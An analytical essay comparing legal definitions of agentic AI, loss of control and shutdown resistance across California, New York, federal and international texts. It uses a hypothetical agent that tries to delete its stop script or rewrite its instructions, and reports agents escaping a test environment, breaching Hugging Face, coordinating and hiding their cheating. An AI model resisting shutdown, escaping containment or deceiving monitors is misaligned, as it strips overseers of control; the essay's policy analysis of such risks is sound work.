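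In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. It defines an *automated system*, in substance, as a computer system that can act without a person having to review its actions or intervene. This definition depends on what the system can do, whereas the American one depends on how someone uses the program. If the company approves every purchase but could switch the approvals off, its agent probably falls within the UN definition and may fall outside the American one.

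The Model Law also prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. Under this rule, a vendor might lose the sale if a company with twelve employees orders 10,000 licences, but not if it orders 100.

Neither definition separates an agent that the company can stop from one that it can't, which is reasonable for contract law. If an engineer stops the maintenance agent at 1:55 but a sub-agent still completes the subscription at 2:00, the seller receives the same order as if nobody had tried to stop anything, and it can't see the company's controls. Making the company pay also gives it a reason to build a more reliable way to stop its agents. But if a legislature borrowed "electronic agent" for a safety law, the term would cover programs that act unattended, including the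 simplest reordering script.

### California's three conditions

Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1106 would have added a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence" to California law. The bill began in February 2026 as a measure on data brokers and still had that title when the Senate passed it 39–0 in May (FastDemocracy, *Data brokers*, 2026). The agent definition appeared in the Assembly in June, so the Senate vote is apparently not evidence of support for its wording.

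The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July, reproduces the June text. It applied to "stochastic" AI, meaning AI with an element of chance in how it produces its outputs. The AI also had to be capable, alone or together with other agentic AI, of meeting all three of these conditions, which lawyers would call limbs:

- **Limb A, planning.** The system works toward "multistep or abstract objectives using dynamic task decomposition or delegation". This may include changing its behaviour "based on outcomes rather than instructions or consent of the user or principal", the principal being the person it acts for.
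- **Limb B, acting.** It controls or executes tasks, runs code externally, uses external tools, makes purchases, or enters accounts that require a login.
- **Limb C, leaving.** It is capable of "egressing the network or shell" of the AI system or of its user. Network egress normally means traffic that leaves a network.

The June text excluded systems that can respond only to direct prompts and have neither network egress nor shell access. This exclusion changed almost nothing, because a system with neither would already fail limb C. Limb B also ruled out few systems, since executing any task seems to satisfy it. In practice, coverage depended on the word "stochastic" and limbs A and C.

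The trading program learned its strategy from past prices, but it always produces the same output from the same data.

| System | Stochastic? | Limb A: plans | Limb B: acts | Limb C: leaves | Covered by the June text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maintenance agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A shopping agent that uses a browser and has no shell access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Only if loading outside websites counts as egress |
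| A trading program that splits large orders and times each part | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chatbot that runs one web search per question | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The **shopping agent** can meet limb C without shell access, because the limb joins "network" and "shell" with "or". If egress has its usual meaning, loading a shop's website is enough. On a narrower reading, the agent itself has to leave the environment it runs in. A vendor that fetches web pages on its own servers and passes them to the agent could then argue that only the browser leaves the network. The agent's legal status would depend on which machine loads the page, although the user's ability to cancel a purchase is the same either way.

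On the narrower reading, limb C would at least identify systems that a stop might not reach, because an agent that can get out of the company's network may also get beyond the company's controls. But it would still cover the maintenance agent whether or not its stop ends every sub-agent and queued job.

The **trading program** falls outside the definition only because it isn't stochastic, even though it can lose a great deal of money in seconds and may have no working stop. Some AI agents might fall outside it too. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, but many operators can change a setting so that it always picks the most likely word. Small variations often remain, but a company could argue that its agent was no longer stochastic, even though it had all the same keys and permissions as before.

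The **chatbot** fails only limb A, and only narrowly. If its vendor added a research mode that divided a question into a dozen searches and chose each one based on the last, the chatbot would probably satisfy all three limbs, even though it would still only return text to the user. The exclusion wouldn't apply, because a web search involves network egress.

The phrase "in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence" is also circular, because it uses the term being defined. Suppose a vendor sells two programs, one that plans and one that carries out the plans. Together they satisfy every part of the definition, but neither is agentic AI by itself, so neither has any other agentic AI to work with. A court could treat the two as a single system, but the vendor could argue that, read literally, the definition covers neither.

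### Three objections and two other drafts

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, supported the bill on condition that the legislature change the definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes CAIDP's three objections, the first of which was to the word "stochastic". CAIDP argued that companies are exploring designs that combine language models with older kinds of autonomous system, and that a non-stochastic agent may be just as dangerous. It added that an enforcement agency would have to establish how stochastic a system was before it could apply the law. The trading program supports the objection to "stochastic".

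CAIDP next objected to requiring all three capabilities. A system that executes tasks and uses outside services by itself would fall outside the definition only because it didn't also leave the network independently. CAIDP argued that experts regard agency as a matter of degree, and that systems can show one or more of its hallmarks.

The last objection was that some details, particularly network egress and the references to purchases and logins, were too narrow or would date quickly. This is persuasive for egress, which causes the problem with the shopping agent. It is weaker for purchases and logins, which are only alternatives within limb B, so no agent is excluded for lacking them.

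CAIDP's own draft removed "stochastic" and joined the parts of the definition with "or", so that planning and executing tasks with little or no human intervention would be enough. But it also required the AI to have "multiple coordinated AI agents", whichever part it met. The shopping agent works alone, so the draft doesn't cover it, no matter how much it can buy. CAIDP intended to widen the definition, but its draft would have excluded many ordinary agents. The draft also doesn't define "AI agent".

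The condition resembles a distinction in a February 2026 OECD research paper, which the committee's analysis also quotes. The OECD describes *AI agents* as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, "using tools as needed" to achieve specific goals. It generally reserves *agentic AI* for several coordinated agents that divide tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods. By these definitions, the shopping agent is an AI agent but not agentic AI, while the maintenance agent and its sub-agents together are agentic AI.

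The paper surveys how researchers use the two terms and doesn't regulate anything. Its descriptions come closest to mentioning open-ended work, but they use "open-ended" for the environments in which agentic AI operates, not for its tasks. A delivery robot in a crowded street has an open-ended environment, but its task ends when it reaches the customer. "Keep the service healthy" is an open-ended task even on a completely predictable server.

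The committee's staff, who favour simple and broad definitions, suggested wording that covers a system "composed of one or more agents" that can split up a task, adjust when circumstances change, and choose or carry out the steps toward a complex objective, for example by using external tools. The system can do this "autonomously or semi-autonomously". Adding "semi-autonomously" prevents a company from arguing that an agent falls outside the law because an engineer approves its changes. The word only broadens the category in the committee's draft, whereas the Pentagon's directive uses "semi-autonomous" to separate weapons whose targets an operator selects from those that select their own.

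### The final text

The committee replaced the June definition with new wording from Cabaldon, rather than adopting its staff's draft or CAIDP's. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the text as amended on 2 July. Agentic AI now meant AI able to work toward "multistep or abstract goals" by dividing them up or delegating them independently, and by adjusting its behaviour "based on results rather than waiting for user instruction or consent". The system also had to be able to act in the world. Running code, using external tools, making purchases and entering accounts became examples of acting, so an agent no longer needed network or shell access to qualify.

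Applied to the same four systems, the three later drafts give different answers:

| System | Staff's wording | CAIDP's wording | Final text, 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintenance agent, with sub-agents | Covers | Covers | Covers |
| The shopping agent, working alone | Covers | Does not cover | Covers |
| The trading program, working alone | Probably covers | Does not cover | Probably covers |
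| The chatbot with one search per question | Probably does not cover | Does not cover | Probably does not cover |

The final text is the more useful of Cabaldon's two versions, but its list of examples ends with "operating outside its own" and no noun follows. The drafter presumably meant "network" or "environment". The omission might not have mattered much in a list of examples, but the bill would have put it into two different codes.

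The exclusion also changed slightly, from a system that "can respond only" to direct prompts in June to one that "only responds" to them in July. The first wording concerns what the system can do, and the second can be read as describing how it behaves. The July exclusion still requires that the system lack network egress or shell access. Suppose a factory runs an agent on an isolated computer to control a robot arm, and the agent never starts work without an instruction. Its operator could argue that the agent only responds to instructions, even if each one sets off an hour of independent planning. The exclusion does not depend on whether the operator can stop the arm during that hour.

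In two of the five matched pairs, stop control and reach, the final definition covers both versions of the maintenance agent because it mentions neither the stop command nor its effect on sub-agents. It also covers both versions in the task pair. The phrase "multistep or abstract goals" includes something like open-ended work, but a multistep goal is enough, and replacing a security certificate takes several steps. The definition also concerns what the system *can* pursue, and the agent that is replacing a certificate tonight could keep the service healthy tomorrow. In the tools pair, the definition covers the agent that runs commands and probably excludes the one that only writes a nightly report, since a report isn't obviously an act "in the world". The definition therefore tracks tool use and none of the first four properties, though the compliance pair needs a closer look.

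### "Outcomes rather than instructions or consent"

The phrase that comes closest to describing a lack of corrigibility is in limb A of the June text, which refers to an AI changing its behaviour on the basis of outcomes "rather than instructions or consent". This fits the version of the maintenance agent that tries to delete its stop script. The company has told the agent to stop, but the agent calculates that stopping will take the website down, so it acts to keep the website up instead of following the instruction. The phrase also fits an agent that restores its old instructions from a backup after the company has rewritten them.

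But the phrase also fits the compliant version. When clearing the error logs doesn't free enough disk space, that agent tries compressing old images instead. It has changed its behaviour because of an outcome, and nobody told it to or consented to that particular step. Any agent that can recover from a failed command does this many times a night, including one that would stop at once if an engineer asked.

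In the June text, "rather than" can mean either *in the absence of* instructions or *in preference to* them. An agent that tries a second method while the engineer sleeps is acting without an instruction, whereas one that carries on after the engineer has said "stop" is putting its goal ahead of the instruction. Only the second behavior is evidence about corrigibility, and the text doesn't distinguish it from the first.

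The June text also introduced the phrase with "may include", so a system could satisfy limb A without behaving in either way. The definition covered both versions in the compliance pair for that reason alone.

In July the phrase became a required element and its meaning narrowed. The system now had to adjust its behaviour on the basis of results "rather than waiting for" instruction or consent. An agent can act without waiting for an instruction and not be disobeying one, so the final text moved away from corrigibility and towards the familiar idea of a system that doesn't need a person while it works. The definition covers both agents that accept a stop and agents that resist it, because either kind can work without waiting.

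The change could matter for an agent designed to take no step until an engineer consents. Such an agent arguably can't adjust its behaviour without waiting, and so isn't agentic AI under the July text. If the vendor provides a setting that turns the consent requirement off, the agent falls within the definition again, because the definition uses the word "can".

To make the June phrase identify resistance, a drafter would have to specify that the system acts *contrary to* an instruction to stop or change. That wording would distinguish the two versions of the agent, but applying it would require evidence of how the agent behaves when someone gives the instruction.

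### What the bill would have done, and how it ended

SB 1106 required California's Office of Emergency Services to consider agentic AI when recommending responses to the threats that AI poses to critical infrastructure. The July amendments also added agentic AI to the annual inventory of systems that state agencies use. The bill did not require companies to provide a way to stop agentic AI.

That inventory would have been more informative than the register in the invented clause, because it would have described the measures in place, "if any", to reduce each system's risks. The statute's examples include cybersecurity controls, privacy controls, risk audits and ways to contest a decision, but not a means of stopping the system. The list is open, so an agency could have reported one. But an agency whose agent had no way to be stopped could have described its password policy and nothing else.

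The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 0, with no registered opposition. The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers the cost of bills. That committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) lists the result on 13 August as "Hold in committee". According to *Outcomes of the Appropriations Suspense Hearings*, an update from CSAC, the association of California's counties, this was the last chance for bills to leave the fiscal committees before the session ended on 31 August, and those that failed to advance were "effectively dead". The two houses' committees held about a quarter of the 854 bills before them. The record gives no reason for holding SB 1106, so its failure isn't evidence that legislators rejected the definition.

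Another bill could still reuse the wording. California's general definition of AI took effect in January 2025 and appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes within eighteen months, according to the committee's analysis. Legislators might just as quickly copy a definition of agentic AI written for an inventory into laws that impose fines.

### A permission that the user can take back

One federal proposal includes something like a stop in its definition. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, defined a *custodial user agent* as a software-based agent that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Warner introduced the bill in July as S. 5051, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Its main purpose is to promote competition by requiring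 large platforms to let people's chosen agents shop, post and change settings for them.

The word "revocable" describes the permission, not the running program. Suppose a traveller authorises an agent to watch hotel prices on a large travel platform and book a room when one falls below $200. If she later withdraws the permission, the agent may keep running on its vendor's servers with her card details, and it could still book a room through a small hotel's own website. The draft covers only platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year, so revoking the agent's access to one of them doesn't block every other way to book.

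In the stop-control pair, both versions of the agent could have a revocable permission while only one has a command that ends the run, and the definition would cover both. The definition does distinguish agents with revocable permissions from agents with irrevocable ones, which is useful but differs from whether a run can be stopped. As with Germany's vehicle rules, the status brings a benefit, here access to the platforms, so vendors have a reason to make the permission revocable.

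The draft puts more of its controls into duties. The Federal Trade Commission would write rules requiring that users have an easy way to revoke a delegation and a way to promptly tell the platform that they have done so. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop technical standards for carrying out revocations in real time. An agent would need specific and revocable permission from the user to pass its authority to an agent operated by another company. The traveller's agent could still start sub-agents operated by its own vendor without asking her, so the rule addresses only part of the reach problem.

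Another duty comes closer to requiring obedience. A custodial user agent must not manage a user's affairs in a way that is "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". The agent would break this rule if it bought another room after the traveller told it to stop buying. A failed attempt to delete the vendor's stop script probably wouldn't break it, since the rule covers only how the agent handles her accounts and transactions. The draft places this duty on the agent itself and requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply.

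The definition also leaves unclear whether the duties continue after a user revokes permission. It refers to an agent that a user has authorised, so once the traveller revokes her permission, the vendor could argue that its program has ceased to be a custodial user agent and that the duties no longer apply. She would lose their protection just when she wanted the agent to stop. A court would probably avoid this result by tying the duties to the original authorisation, but a drafter could remove the doubt by stating that they continue until the agent has stopped acting for the user.

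Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, points out that the bill also leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user and who bears the loss if the agent exceeds its authority. The firm gives the example of an agent that is asked to "book a good hotel in New York" and books a far more expensive room than the user expected. It also notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and visit the platform as if they were the user. Such agents would not use the separate interface that the bill's registration and revocation rules depend on.

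The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a one-page summary with no legal effect, describes AI agents more broadly, as systems that can act "autonomously or according to preestablished rules or objectives". That could include the deterministic trading program, which the June text of SB 1106, published the same month, left out.

### "Allow, deny, or revoke" as a standard

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the research organisation METR found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used an unauthorised message board. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler responded in September with the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that would direct NIST to write standards for finding, identifying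 and controlling AI agents.

The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes standards that would help organisations keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor the agents in real time, and "allow, deny, or revoke an agent's access, actions, and interactions at any time". An organisation should have this power to intervene, but the power doesn't determine which programs count as agents. An agent that nobody can stop would still be an agent, and its operator would be failing to meet the standard.

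The standard might require a complete stop, depending on how NIST interprets the verbs. Revoking the maintenance agent's key ends its *access* but leaves the 3 a.m. job in place, whereas revoking its *actions* could mean cancelling that job too. NIST could make the test precise by requiring an organisation to show that, within a stated time, no sub-agents are running and no queued jobs remain.

The inventory is just as important for reach. A person facing 700 agents can't usefully revoke them one at a time, and can't revoke unlisted ones at all. With a current list of sub-agents, an engineer at the booking company could translate the instruction "stop the maintenance agent" into a specific set of processes and keys to check.

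In the compliance pair, the company could revoke both versions' access, so both would satisfy this part of the standard. The monitoring part would help tell them apart, because it covers detecting agents that behave "outside their approved limits". An attempt to delete the stop script should produce an alert even if it fails. The sponsors' summary includes no duty to find out beforehand whether an agent would make such an attempt.

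Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and that NIST would have a year after enactment to write them. Gottheimer's office says federal agencies and contractors would have to follow the safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. The booking company could ignore the standards unless it wanted, for example, a federal contract to arrange rooms for government employees.

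Singapore has also chosen voluntary guidance. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can use and to decide when a person must approve its actions. These measures reduce the damage an agent can do, but an organisation that followed them would still need a separate stop control to guarantee that someone could halt the agent between approvals.

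Representative Valerie Foushee's (2026) proposed amendment to the 2027 US defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, addresses shutdown more directly. It lists "agent termination controls" among the safeguards that the Defense Department would have to review, and names systems that "resist shutdown" as a risk. Its definition of an advanced AI system still depends on the computing power used in training or on benchmark scores. Resistance to shutdown matters later, when the department decides whether it may spend money on a system that the definition already covers.

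## Testing definitions that name loss of control or resistance to shutdown

A few laws and bills describe AI that escapes or resists control, such as a model that deceives its developer, interferes with a shutdown order or pursues a goal nobody gave it. This wording is much closer to corrigibility than "autonomous" is, but it seldom determines which systems a law covers. Coverage usually depends on how much computing power was used to train the model. Resistance matters later, when it triggers a report or an order.

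### California and New York: what a developer has to report

California's SB 53 is enacted law and has applied since January 2026. It regulates developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. One of its central terms, "catastrophic risk", means roughly a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

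- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The item on cyberattacks depends on whether anyone was supervising the model. A model that attacks a power company while nobody is watching would meet it, even if an engineer could have stopped the attack with one command. Only the item on evading control concerns stopping and correcting the model.

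SB 53's duty to report applies to a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. Two are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The third is "loss of control" of a model that causes death or injury. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but an agent that ignored every command for a week without hurting anyone wouldn't qualify. The fourth, which doesn't require injury, is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

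In the compliance pair, one version of the booking site's maintenance agent accepts a stop and the other tries to delete the stop script. SB 53's deception wording does not separate them, because the resisting agent falls outside it for three reasons. The agent may be acting openly, perhaps logging that it is removing the script to keep the site up. The script belongs to the booking company, whereas SB 53 protects the controls of the model's developer. And a failed attack on a hotel website's stop script hardly suggests a danger to 50 people. The trigger would fit a model that gave its own developer false logs while working on something dangerous. SB 53 therefore tracks one part of corrigibility, honesty toward the developer, and only where the stakes are very high.

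Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that addresses, among other things, the risk of a model circumventing oversight while the company uses it internally. The law doesn't require any developer to be able to shut a model down.

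New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally had a different trigger. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 listed a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Without that proviso, the maintenance agent would meet this description whenever it cleared a full disk that no user had asked it to clear. The March 2026 amendments brought the definitions close to California's, so the matched pairs give the same results. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's.

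### Two texts that describe the shutdown itself

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes loss of control as the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception and resistance to goal modification among the possible causes. Because this wording is about what people can do, it covers both a model that resists shutdown and one whose maker never built a way to stop it. It is therefore one of the few texts that respond to both the stop-control pair and the compliance pair, and "modify" also covers an agent that restores its old instructions from a backup. But loss of control here is a risk that signatories agree to assess and manage. The phrase doesn't determine which models the EU AI Act covers, and nobody breaches the code merely because the risk exists.

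California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model, along with every copy and modified version under the developer's control. Before training began, the developer would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Naming what had to stop would have dealt with part of the reach problem. But the definition left out copies that other people had downloaded, and it didn't mention jobs that an agent had already queued with another company.

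### The AI Kill Switch Act: scope by cost

The AI Kill Switch Act combines a scope definition, a trigger and a duty to maintain a way to stop the system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917 and that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. The quotations below come from the copy on Lieu's website, dated 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

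The bill applies to "covered technology", meaning an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The definition of an AI system includes tools that operate "autonomously" by using AI, but that word doesn't change which systems qualify, because the definition also includes every other kind of AI.

Both versions of the maintenance agent in each matched pair run on the same language model, so the training cost is the same whether the agent obeys or resists, and whether it finishes a task or runs forever. The scope clause therefore tracks none of the five properties. The sponsors presumably chose a cost threshold because it is easy to check and picks out the models likely to be most capable.

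The $100 million threshold also depends on market prices. At an assumed price of $2.50 for an hour on one AI chip, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about five and a half months on 10,000 chips. If the price falls to $2, the same amount of computing costs $80 million. The bill refers to the "prevailing" price without giving a date, so a model might stop being covered because chips had become cheaper. SB 1047 used the same sum but avoided this problem by using prices from the start of training.

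The duties fall on a "covered entity", defined as one that operates the technology or a system that incorporates it, offers the technology to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The booking company is therefore not covered, but the model's provider may be. If "such technology" means one particular model, the provider of a model released in March 2027 has no 2026 revenue from it and owes no duties for it until 2028 at the earliest. If the phrase means covered technology in general, a provider that earned enough from an older model qualifies at once. The second reading makes more sense of the bill. The Secretary of Homeland Security could confirm it by rule, since the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

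### The trigger and the duty

A "covered incident" is any of four events outside testing:

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology;
2. conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
3. the technology concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
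4. a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The bill's examples of the fourth event include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes context, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights.

The provider must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Separately, even if nothing has gone wrong, the provider must maintain the technical ability to stop inference (the running of the model), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down.

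In the five pairs, the person trying to stop the agent must now be the provider, because the booking company has no duties under the bill.

| Pair | Scope: "covered technology" | Trigger: "covered incident" | Duty to be able to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop control: the provider can stop the model, or can't | Covers both | Covers neither | Only the provider that can stop it complies |
| Reach: the stop cancels queued jobs, or leaves them | Covers both | Covers neither | Unclear |
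| Compliance: the agent accepts the stop, or tries to delete the stop script | Covers both | Covers only the resisting agent, if a failed attempt counts | The provider complies in both cases |
| Task: one repair, or keeping the service healthy | Covers both | Covers neither | The provider complies in both cases |
| Tools: the agent runs commands, or only writes a report | Covers both | Covers neither | The provider complies in both cases |

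Among the definitions tested so far in binding texts and bills, the trigger is the first that is plainly about an AI system resisting shutdown. However, it is unclear whether it covers failed attempts. Suppose the company orders a shutdown, the agent tries to delete the stop script, the program around the model blocks the deletion, and the agent halts on time. This could count as interfering with the instruction, or only as trying to. If the agent made the attempt an hour before anyone gave an instruction, there was no instruction to interfere with. The example about "subverting" a shutdown mechanism doesn't require an instruction, but it too seems to describe only successful attempts. Regulators would most want to be warned by a failed attempt, because people are still in control at that point.

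The item on sabotage also doesn't specify who has to do it, whereas the item on concealment requires the technology itself to hide something. An employee could commit sabotage by cutting the connection to the shutdown system, even if the model did nothing wrong, so a report of sabotage isn't by itself evidence that a model lacks corrigibility. The omission may be deliberate, since the government would want to know about sabotage by either a person or a model.

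In the reach pair, stopping inference prevents the agent from producing anything new, but the cloud provider still replaces the servers at 3 a.m. The bill's phrase "shut down such technology" might require more than stopping inference, since its definition of an AI system could include the whole agent as well as the model inside it. But the bill doesn't define a shutdown, so a provider could reasonably claim to have carried one out once the model stopped producing output.

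Another gap in the duty is that a "technical defect that results in a violation" doesn't count as a violation if the provider corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is sensible for a late form, but if the off switch doesn't work, the provider could run the model for four weeks without a working stop and owe no penalty.

### Was the July 2026 incident outside testing?

On 21 July 2026, two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast, quoting Roll Call, reports that OpenAI said the breach happened "during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation" (hacking). The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the breach as one of two incidents whose problems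 the bill addresses. However, the breach began in a test, and the bill requires a covered incident to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions, and uses an adversarial method to find flaws. OpenAI could argue that the breach was part of testing, because it had designed the evaluation that set the agents to work, and such a test is meant to reveal results like an attack. Its best textual argument relies on the words "other structured testing". If structured testing that meets all three requirements is red-teaming, then "other" structured testing must fail at least one of them, which could be the controlled environment.

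The department could reply that an environment isn't controlled once the agents can act outside it. Hugging Face's systems were real rather than simulated, and no test plan included breaking into them. On this reading, the words "other structured testing" would still have a use, covering an ordinary benchmark run in a closed laboratory with no adversarial method. The exclusion presumably exists so that developers can provoke bad behaviour safely without reporting every instance, and that reason doesn't apply when an outsider is harmed.

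The department has the better argument about the breach, though what the agents did before they got out was still part of the test. But a penalty of up to $2 million a day would depend on a court agreeing with the department, and a company could take the other view in good faith and report nothing. Lieu's bill may therefore not cover the event its sponsors cited when they introduced it. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system acts on a computer outside the test environment would resolve the ambiguity.

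According to Broadband Breakfast, another obstacle is that OpenAI hadn't released the evaluated model, while covered systems are those offered to third parties. But the text defines a covered *technology* by computing cost alone and requires only that the covered *entity* offer technology to others. OpenAI sells access to other expensive models, so it is a covered entity on the wider reading of "such technology", and its unreleased model is a covered technology.

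If the breach was outside testing, it still has to match one of the four events. An unintended goal is hard to show because the evaluation had told the models to hack, and only the target was unplanned. Concealment may fit better, since Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the models tried to hide their cheating and coordination.

SB 53's exclusion is narrower and works better here. It applies only to evaluations designed to elicit deception that subverts the developer's controls. A hacking test isn't designed for that, so deception of the developer during one could still be reportable in California. The developer could contest whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, but it couldn't claim the exclusion merely because a test was running.

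### S. 2938: loss of control as something to test for

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy programme. The programme would measure how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill has no exclusion for testing because testing is its purpose. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, lists no action since the bill was referred to the Senate's commerce committee.

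Such an incident can be a loss-of-control scenario, "scheming behavior" or an attempt at either. Because attempts count, the bill distinguishes the two agents in the compliance pair more clearly than the AI Kill Switch Act does. An agent that tries to delete the stop script and fails has still attempted to subvert a shutdown mechanism. Scheming means behaviour intended to deceive designers or operators, so it would fit less well if the agent announced what it was doing.

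The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is also very wide, covering any behaviour contrary to instructions and any departure from operators' rules, with no minimum level of harm. If the booking company tells the agent to keep its nightly report under 200 words and it writes 230, the agent has met the definition. This breadth is tolerable in a programme that collects data, since testers can sort the trivial results from the serious ones, but it would be alarming in a law that let a minister switch the system off.

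S. 2938 also defines "artificial superintelligence". The AI must show, or be easy to modify to show, three characteristics together. It can:

- operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives;
- match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- "potentially" alter or improve the way it works, so that it "could plausibly" escape people's control or supervision.

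The first characteristic comes closer to open-ended goal pursuit than anything else in these texts, and unlike the OECD's research paper it mentions broad objectives as well as open-ended environments. "Keep the service healthy" is a broad objective, but the definition is based on what the AI *can* enable software to do, so it doesn't distinguish the agent on that task from the same agent replacing one certificate. It could distinguish two models if one lost track of the task after an hour and the other worked well for a month.

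The third characteristic is also a capacity, this time to escape oversight. Suppose both agents in the compliance pair can edit the file that holds their own instructions. One leaves it alone, and the other rewrites it to remove the order to stop. Both have the capacity to change themselves in ways that could circumvent control, and the words "potentially" and "could plausibly" make the definition even easier to meet. So the definition covers both or neither, depending on how capable the model is otherwise.

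Meeting the definition would have few immediate consequences. The Energy Department would assess the potential for superintelligence and prepare options for Congress, up to nationalisation, but the duty to take part in the programme depends on computing power. A developer would have to participate to deploy a large model, but the bill itself wouldn't prevent deployment even if the tests found that the model subverted its shutdown mechanism every time.

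Both this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act define AI by reference to "human-defined objectives", the older OECD wording, and then describe AI that pursues goals nobody intended. An agent that has drifted from its instructions still counts as AI under S. 2938, as it does under Mississippi's definition, because the wording in S. 2938 depends on what the technology *enables* software to do.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: traits instead of conduct

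In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that attaches far heavier consequences to a definition of superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban both kinds of system. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and S. 2938, until a new federal department had staff and rules.

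The first alternative doesn't mention control at all, so the bill bans a system that outperforms people at most tasks even if it stops whenever its operator asks. Explaining his reason to the Associated Press, Sanders asked whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A supporter can defend the definition by arguing that nobody could rely on an apparently obedient system once it was that capable, and that exempting it would therefore be a mistake. This argument resembles Soares and colleagues' worry about systems that would resist if they could.

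The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of this term as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers.

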